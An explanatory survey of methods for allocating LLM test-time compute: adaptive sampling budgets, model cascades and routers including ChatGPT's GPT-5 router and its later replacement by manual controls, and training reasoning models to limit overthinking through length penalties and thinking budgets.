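In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) grouped questions by difficulty and chose the best way to use a given budget for each group, an approach they called compute-optimal scaling. As Bae points out, they acknowledge that they did not count the computation used to estimate difficulty. That computation can be large. If a system with a budget of 16 samples per question draws another 16 to estimate each question's difficulty, it doubles the number of samples it uses.

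In *Learning How Hard to Think*, Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained a predictor of how much an additional sample would improve the result, which is closer to measuring the benefit of sampling than the difficulty of the question. For mathematics and code, it predicts the success probability p, which is then used to calculate the marginal gains. When they divided the questions into three equal groups by predicted p, small budgets went mostly to the easy and medium groups and the largest budget went mostly to the hard group, the same shift as in the example with 12 and 36 samples.

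According to Bae, the savings in conversation were 0% to 10% on the full set of prompts. They reached 25% to 40% only on a subset made up of the prompts whose answers varied least and most in quality. This subset suits adaptive allocation unusually well because extra samples are nearly useless for the half whose answers vary least.

### Two samples as a probe

A system can use its first few samples, instead of a separate predictor, to decide where the rest should go. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (Nguyen, 2026) draws two samples for every question. If they agree, the question gets no more. The method splits the remaining budget equally among the questions whose two samples disagree, then chooses each answer by majority vote over all of that question's samples. With four questions and a budget of 16 samples, the first round uses eight. If the samples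 disagree on two of the questions, each of those gets four more, for a total of six.

Nguyen derives this from the marginal-gain formula, using disagreement to estimate p. But two samples can only agree or disagree, so the formula has just two kinds of question to distinguish. With an average of four samples per question, the accuracy over five benchmarks was:

| Model | Four samples each | Adaptive-Consistency | Two-sample probe |
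|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.0% | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.5% | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 61.8% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63.5% | 66.4% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.6% | 73.5% | 73.1% |

The probe improved on an equal split by 2.3 points on average, but Adaptive-Consistency did slightly better than the probe for the two largest models. To reach an average of four samples, Adaptive-Consistency needed its threshold tuned separately for each model, dataset and budget, whereas the probe meets any budget exactly. The probe's advantage over an equal split shrank as the budget grew, and at 16 samples per question no result significantly favoured the probe.

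The probe can't distinguish questions that need a few more votes from questions the model can't answer, since both produce disagreement. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems, the hardest of five levels received the most samples, 4.8 on average, but gained only 1.5 points, while the second-easiest level received 3.3 and gained 3.4 points.

More probe samples would separate these cases better but leave less of the budget to distribute. Nguyen found that two probe samples worked best at average budgets of up to 12. *HS-STaR* (2025), which samples solutions to use as training data, reports the same trade-off and found that three worked best.

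### Setting a price for computation

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, treat the division as a problem with one shared constraint, which is to maximise average accuracy while the average number of samples stays within a budget. They solve it by putting a price λ on each sample. Every question then gets the number of samples b with the highest

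accuracy with b samples − λ × b

Suppose each question's score is its accuracy minus a penalty of 0.02 per sample. A question whose accuracy rises from 35% with one sample to 90% with 16 scores 0.33 with one and 0.58 with 16, so it gets 16. A question whose accuracy rises only from 95% to 97% scores 0.93 with one and 0.65 with 16, so it gets one. Raising the penalty never increases the total number of samples, so a simple search finds the penalty that uses up the budget. Once the penalty is set, the system can decide about each question separately.

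To measure these accuracies, Zhai and colleagues drew 48 answers to each of 200 MATH problems and took majority votes among 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of them. They then trained a small classifier to predict the best number of samples from simple features of a question, such as its length and whether it contains fractions. With an average budget of three samples, accuracy was as follows:

| Model | Same number for all | Random numbers | Classifier | Best choice with hindsight |
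|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.7% | 53.4% | 57.5% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.4% | 48.7% | 52.6% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.1% | 51.5% | 55.4% | 56.8% |

The paper's method gains about 4 points over giving questions random numbers of samples, which is the fairer comparison because it used nearly the whole budget. The paper emphasises the larger gain of 5 to 6 points over giving every question the same number. But that number had to be one of five permitted values, so the baseline drew two samples per question rather than three, and a vote between two samples is no better than a single sample.

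Even this may be too high. The paper's formal list of features leaves out the model's accuracy on a single attempt, but its analysis of influential features includes it. The classifier may therefore have used information that a system can't have without the right answers. The classifier also matched the hindsight choice in 91% to 99% of cases in the main results but only 82% in a separate comparison with random held-out data, so the main results may include questions it was trained on.

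The hindsight allocation for DeepSeek-V3 gave 69% of questions a single sample, even with an average budget of three per question, and gave 7% of them 16. Going from one sample to 16 raised accuracy by 7.2 points on problems of medium difficulty, 5.2 on easier ones and 2.9 on harder ones. Extra samples therefore help most on medium-difficulty problems under majority voting too, although the formula p(1 − p)^k describes coverage, not votes.

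### Improving the odds with solved examples

So far, p has stayed the same from one attempt to the next. A system can also try to raise it, for example by retrying at a higher effort setting or changing the prompt. If a change raised p from 0.02 to 0.2, the probability that at least one of eight attempts succeeds would rise from 15% to 83%. This is a far larger difference than any division of the samples could make.

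*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) combines adaptive allocation with changes to the prompt. The system first attempts every question and removes those it solves. In three further rounds, it retries only the unsolved questions, with up to three similar questions and the model's own solutions to them added to the prompt. As it solves more questions, it has more examples to draw on.

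The experiments separate the two ideas by including a system that also retries only unsolved questions but never changes the prompt:

| Share of questions solved after four rounds | Unchanged prompt | Random examples | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinervaMath, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with thinking | 52.9% | 52.2% | 66.2% |
| MATH-500, GPT-4.1 mini | 92.4% | 94.4% | 95.6% |

MinervaMath contains 272 mathematical reasoning questions, and MATH-500 is a selection of 500 MATH problems. On MinervaMath, random examples didn't help, so the gain there came from the similarity of the examples, not just from showing the model what a solution looks like. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the method used 24% fewer tokens than retrying with an unchanged prompt, even counting its longer prompts.

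Allocation alone contributed little. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, across five benchmarks with thinking on and off, retrying only unsolved questions scored 0 to 1.7 points higher than dividing the budget equally, with a similar number of output tokens. Using similar examples added another 0.6 to 15.4 points.

In the main experiments, the system checked its attempts against the answer key, which also guaranteed that every solved example ended in the right answer. Such checking is realistic for programs with good tests, but not for most mathematics or science questions. Smaller experiments replaced the answer key with agreement among samples or another model's judgment, and the method still did better. The method also depends on having related questions to learn from. On 60 questions chosen to be as different as possible, it solved 55.0%, compared with 53.3% for the unchanged prompt, a difference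 of one question.

### When is reallocation worthwhile?

If all questions respond to extra samples in the same way, an equal division is best. The possible gain should therefore depend on how much the questions differ. Bae (2026), in *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?*, tested this on three neural networks for the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. These networks are not language models, but they also generate many candidate answers and keep the best. Bae measured how much longer their routes were than near-optimal ones, and how much the best division of samples, averaging 100 per problem, would reduce this excess.

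On problems like those in training, it reduced the excess by at most 2.5%. When half of the problems had their cities in clusters, it reduced the excess by 13.3% and 11.8% for the two networks that handled clusters badly, but by only 0.5% for the third, which handled them well.

Bae then built hundreds of problem sets that varied in both average difficulty and the spread of difficulty. With average difficulty held constant, sets with a wider spread gained more for every combination of network and problem type. For the two networks with sizeable gains, the rank correlation between spread and gain was 0.78 to 0.81 when the problems differed in clustering and 0.43 to 0.51 when they differed in the number of cities. Average difficulty did not reliably predict the gain, because harder sets gained more in the first case and less in the second.

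A system that has to use part of its sampling budget to make the estimates could also achieve most of the possible gain. Bae drew 20 samples per problem, fitted a curve to how the best route improved with more samples, and divided the rest of the budget according to the predicted improvements, refitting the curves halfway through. Counting all samples, this achieved 88% and 93% of the best possible gain for the two networks that performed poorly on clusters. For the third network, it did slightly worse than an equal division because the differences it relied on were mostly noise.

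A repair step that takes about three milliseconds shortened routes far more than any division of the samples did. The step repeatedly replaces two links in a route whenever that makes the route shorter. For one network, better allocation reduced the average excess length from 28.2% to 24.3%, while the repair step alone reduced it to 2.5%. Using both gave 2.8%, slightly worse than the repair step alone.

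The finding about spread doesn't directly apply to questions that are either solved or not. More samples can nearly always make a route a little shorter, but they are useless on a question that the model can't solve. Suppose that half of the questions in a set have p = 0.9 and the other half have p = 0. The spread is as wide as it could reasonably be, but with four samples per question, the system already solves 99.99% of the first half and can never solve any of the second. Bae concludes that average difficulty also matters for such tasks, and the possible gain from dividing the budget differently depends on how many questions lie between these extremes at the planned budget.

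## Model cascades and ChatGPT's router

A system can also pass a question to a stronger model instead of drawing more samples from the same one. A cascade does this after checking a weaker model's answer, while a router does it before any model has answered.

### What a cascade costs

Suppose that an answer from the cheap model costs 1 unit and one from the strong model costs 10. The cascade pays for the cheap answer every time and for the strong one on a share e of requests, so

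mean cost = 1 + 10e

If 20% of requests escalate, the cascade uses an average of 3 units per request, 70% less than sending everything to the strong model. The saving disappears when 1 + 10e = 10, at an escalation rate of 90%, and above that rate the cascade uses more computation than the strong model alone. In general, the break-even rate is 1 − (weaker model's computation ÷ strong model's computation), so a cascade needs a wide gap in computation between its models. If the strong model uses only twice as much as the weaker one, the saving disappears at 50% escalation.

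These have to be costs per answer, because the model with the lower listed price per token can cost more per answer, as in Chen and colleagues' lottery problem.

A router that sends the same 20% of requests to the strong model pays 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 units, plus whatever the router itself costs to run. It never buys an answer that it then throws away:

| Share reaching the strong model | Mean cost, cascade | Mean cost, router |
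|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 10.0 |

With prices this far apart, getting the cheap model's answer before deciding whether to use the strong one costs very little. The added delay can be more significant. If the cheap model takes 2 seconds and the strong one 20, an escalated request takes 22 seconds plus the time for the check, and users can't start reading the cheap model's answer until it passes the check.

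The cascade's accuracy depends mostly on the check. Suppose the weaker model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The stronger model answers 95% of those correctly and 70% of the others, for 900 in all. The check accepts 95% of the weaker model's right answers and 25% of its wrong ones, so the cascade keeps 760 right answers and 50 wrong ones and sends the other 190 questions to the stronger model. If the check's mistakes are unrelated to the stronger model's, the stronger model answers 143 of the 190 correctly. The cascade then gets 903 right, using an average of 2.9 units of computation per question instead of 10. It slightly outscores the stronger model because it keeps some right answers to questions that the stronger model gets wrong.

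Escalating 190 questions at random would give only 819 right answers. A check or router is choosing well only if it gets more right answers than escalating the same number of questions at random.

### FrugalGPT and RouteLLM

The best-known early cascade of language models is *FrugalGPT*, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). It checks each answer with a small language model trained on questions with known answers. This model takes the question and the answer and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be right. If the score reaches a threshold, the cascade returns the answer. Otherwise, the cascade sends the question to the next model. An optimiser chooses the models, their order and their thresholds to maximise accuracy while keeping the average cost within a budget. Training the scoring model and choosing these settings require labelled examples that resemble the questions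 the system will get later.

A cascade can have more than two models, but an extra model saves computation only if enough of its answers pass the check. Take three models that use 1, 3 and 10 units of computation per question, and suppose that 40% of the first model's answers fail. Sending those questions straight to the third model gives an average of 5 units per question. If the second model tries them first and half of its answers pass, the average is 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.2. If only a quarter pass, the average is 5.2, so skipping the second model would use less computation.

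*FrugalGPT* matched the accuracy of the best single model, such as GPT-4, at up to 98% lower cost, or beat GPT-4's accuracy by 4% at the same cost. By the formula above, a cascade can save 98% only if about 2% or less of the total work goes to the strong model, so much cheaper models must have been able to answer nearly every question in the test with the 98% saving.

*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) is a router that sends each question to either a strong model or a weak one. It was trained mainly on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. From these votes, the router learned to estimate the probability that the strong model's answer to a new question would win. It uses the strong model if this probability reaches a threshold. The operator can raise the threshold to save more money. In some tests,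 *RouteLLM* cut costs by more than half without a noticeable loss of quality.

Votes are cheaper to collect than correct answers, and they also work for open questions with no single right answer. But a reader may vote for style, and a win for the strong model doesn't mean the weak model's answer was inadequate. If both answers to a simple question are right and the strong model's is a little nicer to read, the vote still trains the router to choose the strong model.

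### How far routers beat simple baselines

Both results come from the developers' own tests of models that are long out of date. Later benchmarks compare many routers on the same test. For *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 33 models to questions from 21 datasets. In one part of the benchmark, routers chose among 20 small models of about 7 billion parameters each. Cost hardly matters in this part, which tests whether a router can identify what each model is good at.

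The simplest rival to a router is to send everything to the one model with the best average. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average accuracies from the benchmark:

| How the model is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8% |
| RouterDC | 61.3% |
| Always the best single model | 68.0% |
| GraphRouter | 70.3% |
| EmbedLLM | 71.2% |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.9% |
| Avengers | 71.9% |
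| Best model for each dataset, with hindsight | 73.1% |
| Oracle | 91.6% |

The best router scores 3.9 points higher than the best single model, while RouterDC does worse than using no router. The four leading methods score within two points of one another, although they differ greatly in complexity. Avengers works mostly by grouping similar questions, and its routing needs no neural-network training.

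Li and colleagues suspect that these routers mainly learn to recognise a question's subject. A rule that sends every question in a dataset to the model that does best on that dataset scores 73.1%, slightly higher than all of the routers. Many routers use a separate language model to turn each question into a list of numbers, and replacing a 7-billion-parameter model with a 23-million-parameter one for this step made no significant difference. One would expect this result if the routers mainly need to distinguish between subjects such as mathematics and code.

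The oracle scores nearly 20 points above the best router, but some of that gap comes from lucky guesses. The oracle counts a question as solved if any of the 20 models got it right. If 20 models guessed independently on a multiple-choice question with four options, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time, and no router could predict which one.

Part of the gap may still be real. On 410 questions that at most three models answered correctly, the Avengers router picked a correct model 24.6% of the time. Picking at random would succeed at most 15% of the time, so the router's choices reflected some useful information about individual questions, though not much. He and colleagues' forecasts from bug reports reflected even less.

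The other part of the benchmark covers 13 leading models with very different prices, of which GPT-5 is the best. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Both figures use the setting that turned out best for each router, but an operator has to choose the setting beforehand. Several routers never matched GPT-5 at any setting. Li and colleagues single out *FrugalGPT* and HybridLLM, another early method, as having trouble saving money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter, a commercial service, was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because it chose from its own list of models. The strongest method was Avengers-Pro, which again relies on clustering.

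Other comparisons also cast doubt on elaborate routers. In *RouterEval* (2025), most of the routers tested did worse than the best single model in most settings. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* also cites a 2026 comparison of 21 routers by Lu and others, in which a nearest-neighbour rule did about as well as much more elaborate systems. The rule finds the most similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them.

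Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RouterArena*, tested twelve complete routing systems on 8,400 questions. Their main score combines accuracy A with a cost score C, which runs from 0 for the most expensive model to 1 for the cheapest on a logarithmic scale:

score = 1.1 × A × C / (0.1 × A + C)

This weighting favours accuracy. A router with 70% accuracy that costs $1 per thousand questions scores 0.67, and one that costs $10 needs about 79% accuracy to tie. An operator who would not pay ten times as much for nine more percentage points of accuracy would need a different weighting, which could change the ranking.

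*RouterArena* includes two simple baselines, a nearest-neighbour rule that came eleventh on this score and a small neural network that came tenth. The ranking can't show whether more elaborate routers beat them through better routing or better models, because the systems didn't all choose from the same models. The two baselines chose among models from 2023, such as Claude 2 and Llama 2, while several rivals had much newer ones.

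Comparing each router with the best model in its own pool avoids this problem. Most routers were about as accurate as that model and cost about as much, because they used it for nearly every question. Two routers, vLLM-SR and CARROT, did better, cutting costs by about 35% while losing less than 2% in accuracy. NIRT-BERT matched its best model's accuracy but cost 3.78 times as much. *RouteLLM* got more questions right with the cheapest suitable model than any other system rated on this measure, but it ranked second to last in the share of its pool's possible accuracy it achieved.

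The commercial routers and several academic ones also often chose a different model when Lu and colleagues paraphrased a question or added typing errors. Someone who wants the expensive model can exploit this. Most routers took less than a tenth of a second to decide, which is negligible compared with the time taken to generate the answer.

Benchmarks have mostly left out the waiting time for an answer. Li and colleagues describe two models with similar accuracy and cost on a test of tool use, but one took about 262 seconds and the other 32. They knew of no router that weighed accuracy, cost and waiting time together.

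### The router in GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. The company told users in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that they no longer needed to choose the "right" model for a task. A fast model would answer most questions, a slower reasoning model would take the harder ones, and a router would decide between them.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the request needed tools, and explicit intent, such as the words "think hard about this" in the prompt. OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. Once users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of both models took over. OpenAI planned to merge everything into a single model "in the near future".

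Each kind of evidence has a weakness. Users who switch to the reasoning model have probably noticed a bad answer, so switching doesn't reveal the wrong answers that users believe. At launch, only paying users had a menu for switching between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking, so that evidence came mostly from them. Preferences can be influenced by style, as with the votes behind *RouteLLM*. Measured correctness is the most direct evidence, but it is available only for questions with checkable answers.

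Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that after the launch developers complained of worse performance, other users missed the older models OpenAI had removed, and many blamed the router. OpenAI said it had fixed buggy routing. It also raised usage limits and brought back GPT-4o for paying users. The complaints can't show how much of the trouble the router caused, because the routing fault, the new models and the loss of the old ones all arrived within days of each other.

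On 12 August, five days after the launch, OpenAI added a choice of "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), most users would want Auto. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that users could now hover over a button to see which model had written an answer, and that some users suspected OpenAI of using the router to steer costly requests to cheaper models.

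But shortly after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users who used reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. So far more people were getting the expensive models than before, though individual requests may still have gone to a cheaper model than the user would have chosen.

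Altman credited the router with the rise. That is plausible for free users, most of whom had probably never selected a reasoning model. It is less certain for Plus subscribers, who could also select Thinking themselves and may have done so just to try a much-discussed new model.

An increase of this size can require much more computation. If the figures were shares of requests, and a fast answer took 1 unit of computation and a reasoning answer took 10, the mean for a free request would have risen by half, from about 1.09 to 1.63 units. For Plus it would have nearly doubled, from 1.63 to 3.16. But the figures count users, and someone who gets one reasoning answer and fifty fast ones still counts as a user of reasoning, so the true increase was probably smaller.

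### Why free users lost automatic switching

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

In its release note, OpenAI gives the reason as "to maximize choice". This doesn't explain much, since paying users had both automatic switching and manual selection, and free users lost one of the two.

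WIRED reported a different reason, which The Decoder summarises. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that the feature might return once the technology improved. The two accounts are compatible, since people who dislike waiting will both say so and come back less often. However, the claim about daily use comes from one unnamed source, and OpenAI did not mention daily use in its statement to WIRED.

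Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* interprets the change as a way to save money. Saving money would help explain why only the free and cheapest plans lost the feature, but this explanation is an inference from OpenAI's incentives, and no source inside the company supports it. All three motives could have played a part.

Even if the report about daily use is right, the router may have chosen well by its own measure. Suppose reasoning raises the chance of a right answer from 90% to 93% but takes two minutes longer. A router trained to maximise correctness should choose reasoning every time, but many people with a casual question would rather have the quick answer, so the router would drive users away. To prevent this, it would also have to optimise for waiting time, which Li and colleagues found missing from research on routers.

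### From a router to a slider

Paying users kept automatic switching for another nine months, though it became less prominent with each redesign:

| Date | Plans | How ChatGPT set the amount of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Free, Go | Instant by default, Thinking by hand |
| 17 March 2026 | Plus, Pro and workplace plans | Choice of Instant, Thinking or Pro, depending on the plan, with automatic switching as a setting |
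| 10 June 2026 | Plus, Pro | Choice of Instant, Medium or High, with a setting that let Instant switch to Medium |
| 14 September 2026 | Plus, Pro | Choice by hand only |

The June menu also had an Extra High level and two Pro levels for subscribers to the Pro plan. Most of the levels were old ones with new names. Thinking Standard became Medium, and Thinking Extended became High. Users now chose an effort level, whereas in earlier menus they had chosen between kinds of model.

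In August 2026, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro users a slider for the amount of thinking and gave free and Go users a Think button. In September, it retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro users worldwide, though ChatGPT can still switch by itself for safety purposes.

GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT on 7 October 2026 and kept the manual controls. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that one model, GPT-6 Sol, now serves every level from Instant to Extra High, and that only the Pro level uses a different model, GPT-6 Astra. This goes some way towards the single model that OpenAI had announced in the system card, except that the user sets the level. Free and Go users have just the default and the Think button. (OpenAI's own pages disagree on whether these run on GPT-6 Luna or GPT-5.6 Luna.)

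At the end of October 2026, automatic switching was still available as a setting in ChatGPT Business, where Instant can use additional thinking when ChatGPT classifies a request as needing it. ChatGPT also still changes models when a user reaches a usage limit, regardless of how hard the next question is. On the $200 Pro plan, for example, someone who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro moves to GPT-5.6 at Medium.

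### What outsiders can tell about the router's accuracy

A router between a fast model and a reasoning model can make two kinds of mistake. It can send a question to the fast model when only the reasoning model would have got it right, or to the reasoning model when the fast model would have done just as well. Counting either kind requires knowing what both models would have answered. OpenAI could run both on a sample of requests, but a user normally sees only one answer.

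The system card gives no accuracy figure for the router, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists its architecture among the details OpenAI did not disclose. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who helped develop GraphRouter, told Goldman he believed that GPT-5's router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, which would explain some contradictory answers, but he couldn't confirm it.

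Altman's usage figures don't measure how well the router chooses which requests need reasoning. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 requests would benefit from reasoning, and that the router sends 70 to the reasoning model. The share sent to reasoning would be 7% whether the router picked exactly the right 70 or chose at random and found about five of them.

*RouterArena* provides some outside evidence that GPT-5 uses more computation on harder questions. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the twelve systems on easy, medium and hard questions, and it cost much more to run on the hard ones than on the easy ones. But reasoning models tend to write more on hard questions, which could explain the increase even if the router contributed nothing. GPT-5's overall rank of seventh is also hard to interpret, because the table gives its result for only one of the six measures, the combined score for accuracy and cost,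 where it came fifth. The missing results include those for how well it chose between models.

A more direct test of the router was possible while Auto, Fast and Thinking were all available. An outsider could take questions with known answers, run each several times in all three modes, and check which model Auto had used. If Fast was usually wrong on a question and Thinking was usually right, Auto should have chosen Thinking. This would give the rate of each kind of routing error on those questions.

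Extending those rates to ordinary use would be much harder. The router also considered the type of conversation, and a list of test questions covers little of what people normally discuss with ChatGPT. OpenAI retrained the router continuously, so a result from September might not hold in November. Later versions also made the switches harder to see. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a user who selected Thinking always saw a trace of the reasoning, but when Instant switched to Thinking automatically and the reasoning was brief, the trace might not appear. Counting traces would therefore have missed some switches, most likely those on borderline questions, where the router's choice matters most.

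## Reasoning models that decide how long to think

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so it can vary its computation by writing more or less. The usual training does little to encourage shorter working. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes the standard method, which trains the model on mathematics and code problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore gets the same reward whether it takes 100 tokens or 10,000.

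### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked several models for the sum of 2 and 3. Reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as conventional language models to reach the same answer. One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, had the answer after 39 tokens but continued to 901. It solved the problem 13 times in all, using methods such as counting objects, subtracting to check the result, and converting the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

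Chen and colleagues tested QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of mathematics problems. They divided each response into solutions, stretches of text that each reach an explicit answer. In more than 92% of the responses that contained a right answer, the first solution was already right. On ASDIV, a set of primary-school word problems, QwQ's first solution took up 39% of the average response.

Their measure of waste, outcome efficiency, is the share of a response's tokens written by the time the right answer first appears, averaged over all problems. A response that never reaches the right answer counts as 0. For QwQ's answer to 2 + 3, it is 39 ÷ 901, or 4.3%. The table compares DeepSeek-R1 with Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model:

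| Test | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1 | Outcome efficiency of DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 95.6%, 166 tokens | 97.1%, 845 tokens | 45.9% |
| GSM8K | 92.6%, 220 tokens | 96.4%, 1,056 tokens | 48.9% |
| MATH500 | 75.4%, 553 tokens | 96.4%, 2,704 tokens | 51.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 used about five times as many tokens on every test as the model it was compared with. It was 21 points more accurate on the competition problems in MATH500 but only 1.5 points more accurate on ASDIV. The two models differ in other ways too, so thinking may not explain the whole gap in accuracy.

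Outcome efficiency somewhat exaggerates the waste because it is calculated using the correct answer, which the model doesn't have while solving the problem. To catch wrong answers, the model has to check right ones too. Chen and colleagues' own remedy suggests that some checking is useful. They drew ten answers to each training problem, discarded the wrong ones, and trained QwQ to prefer a shortened right answer to the longest one. When they cut the preferred answer after its first correct solution, the trained model averaged 1,016 tokens on MATH500 and got 91.0% right. When they kept one further solution as a check, it averaged 1,331 tokens and got 92.8% right, almost matching the original model, which averaged 2,408 tokens and got 93.0% right. But the difference between the two trained models is only nine problems out of 500, so chance could explain some of it.

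*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) points out that most of the early evidence on overthinking came from mathematics and science. Repeated solutions are also easiest to detect in these subjects, because a program can compare each solution's final answer with the previous one.

### A price for every token

Developers can discourage needless reasoning by subtracting a price λ for each token from the reward:

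reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − λ × tokens

Suppose that a model can answer an easy problem after 500 tokens or 4,000, and a hard one after 4,000 or 12,000. The average rewards at two prices per thousand tokens are:

| Problem | Tokens | Chance of a right answer | Reward at λ = 0.01 | Reward at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 98% | 0.975 | 0.955 |
| Easy | 4,000 | 99% | 0.95 | 0.79 |
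| Hard | 4,000 | 30% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Hard | 12,000 | 60% | 0.48 | 0.00 |

With the lower length penalty, the best policy is to think briefly about the easy problem and at length about the hard one. With the higher penalty, the best policy is to think briefly about both, and accuracy on the hard problem falls from 60% to 30%. The best policy changes at a penalty of 0.0375 per thousand tokens, because the last 8,000 tokens raise the chance of success by 3.75 percentage points per thousand. A length penalty can therefore shorten thinking on hard problems even when longer thinking would help a lot in total, because the gain per token is small. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) notes that the penalty applies to every added token, whether or not that token is useful.

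Thinking briefly on hard problems isn't necessarily a mistake. The token penalty works like the one that Zhai and colleagues put on samples, and using the same penalty for all problems gives the highest average accuracy for a given average number of tokens. Brief thinking is a mistake if errors on hard problems matter more than other errors, or if the eventual user would accept more tokens for a right answer than the training penalty allows.

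Training may also shorten hard cases simply because the model picks up a general habit of writing less. Chen and colleagues' training had no explicit price per token and used only right answers as examples, yet it cut tokens by nearly as much on AIME as on primary-school sums:

| Test | Tokens, before → after | Reduction | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 742 → 382 | 49% | 96.9% → 96.8% |
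| GSM8K | 773 → 417 | 46% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| MATH500 | 2,408 → 1,331 | 45% | 93.0% → 92.8% |
| GPQA | 3,228 → 2,086 | 35% | 59.6% → 59.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 9,481 → 5,155 | 46% | 46.7% → 43.3% |

The drop on AIME is one problem out of 30, so the test is too small to show whether the shorter reasoning hurt accuracy. Preferring short correct answers is also risky on hard problems, where the shortest correct attempt out of ten may have been right by luck.

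*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* uses a shared token limit instead of a penalty on each token. The model works through several problems in a row within the limit, and its reward is the share it gets right, with unfinished problems counted as wrong. Extra tokens spent on one problem therefore reduce the reward only when they leave too few for another. Suppose there are three problems, and extra reasoning raises the chance of solving one of them by 20 percentage points. If the others still fit, the average reward rises by 6.7 points. If the extra reasoning also crowds out a problem that the model would have solved 90% of the time, the average reward loses 30 points, for a net drop of 23.3.

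### Length targets, budgets and effort levels

Training with a fixed penalty on length gives the model a single trade-off between accuracy and length. Other methods let the user choose the trade-off, or train the model to recognize when to skip thinking.

L1, a method that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published in 2025, puts a length target in the prompt and trains the model to meet it:

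reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − α × |target − tokens|

With α = 0.0003 and a target of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer earns a reward of 0.85 whether it uses 500 tokens or 1,500. The penalty for short answers encourages padding on easy problems. A second version of L1 treats the target as a maximum, so the model can finish easy problems early.

AdaptThink, also from 2025, trains a model to choose between thinking and answering directly. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and any direct answer earns a small bonus. If the bonus is 0.05, answering directly gives a higher average reward whenever it lowers accuracy by less than five points. On a question that the model gets right 97% of the time directly and 98% with thinking, the average rewards are 1.02 and 0.98, so it should answer directly. If the accuracies are 20% and 80%, the rewards are 0.25 and 0.80, so it should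 think. Before this training, a reasoning model almost never answers directly, so it would not discover the bonus by itself. AdaptThink therefore makes it skip thinking in half of the practice attempts. On three mathematics tests, the method shortened the responses of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 53% on average and raised accuracy by 2.4 points.

Deciding how long to think can save a lot of computation because thinking helps much more on some questions than on others. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), Qwen3-235B-A22B with thinking switched off got 96.9% of the easy questions right but only 18.9% of the hard ones. It still wrote about 1,500 tokens per hard question, so some of the working presumably moved into the visible answer, where a system that counts only thinking tokens would miss it.

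Qwen3 also lets the user set a thinking budget. When the thinking reaches the budget, the system cuts it off and inserts an instruction to answer now from the reasoning so far because time is limited. The ability to answer from unfinished reasoning emerged after Qwen's developers trained the model to work both with and without thinking, though they didn't train it specifically for this. The model isn't given the budget beforehand, so it can't plan for it. It usually finishes easy problems before the limit, so most of the savings come from the problems on which it thinks longest, which tend to be the hard ones.

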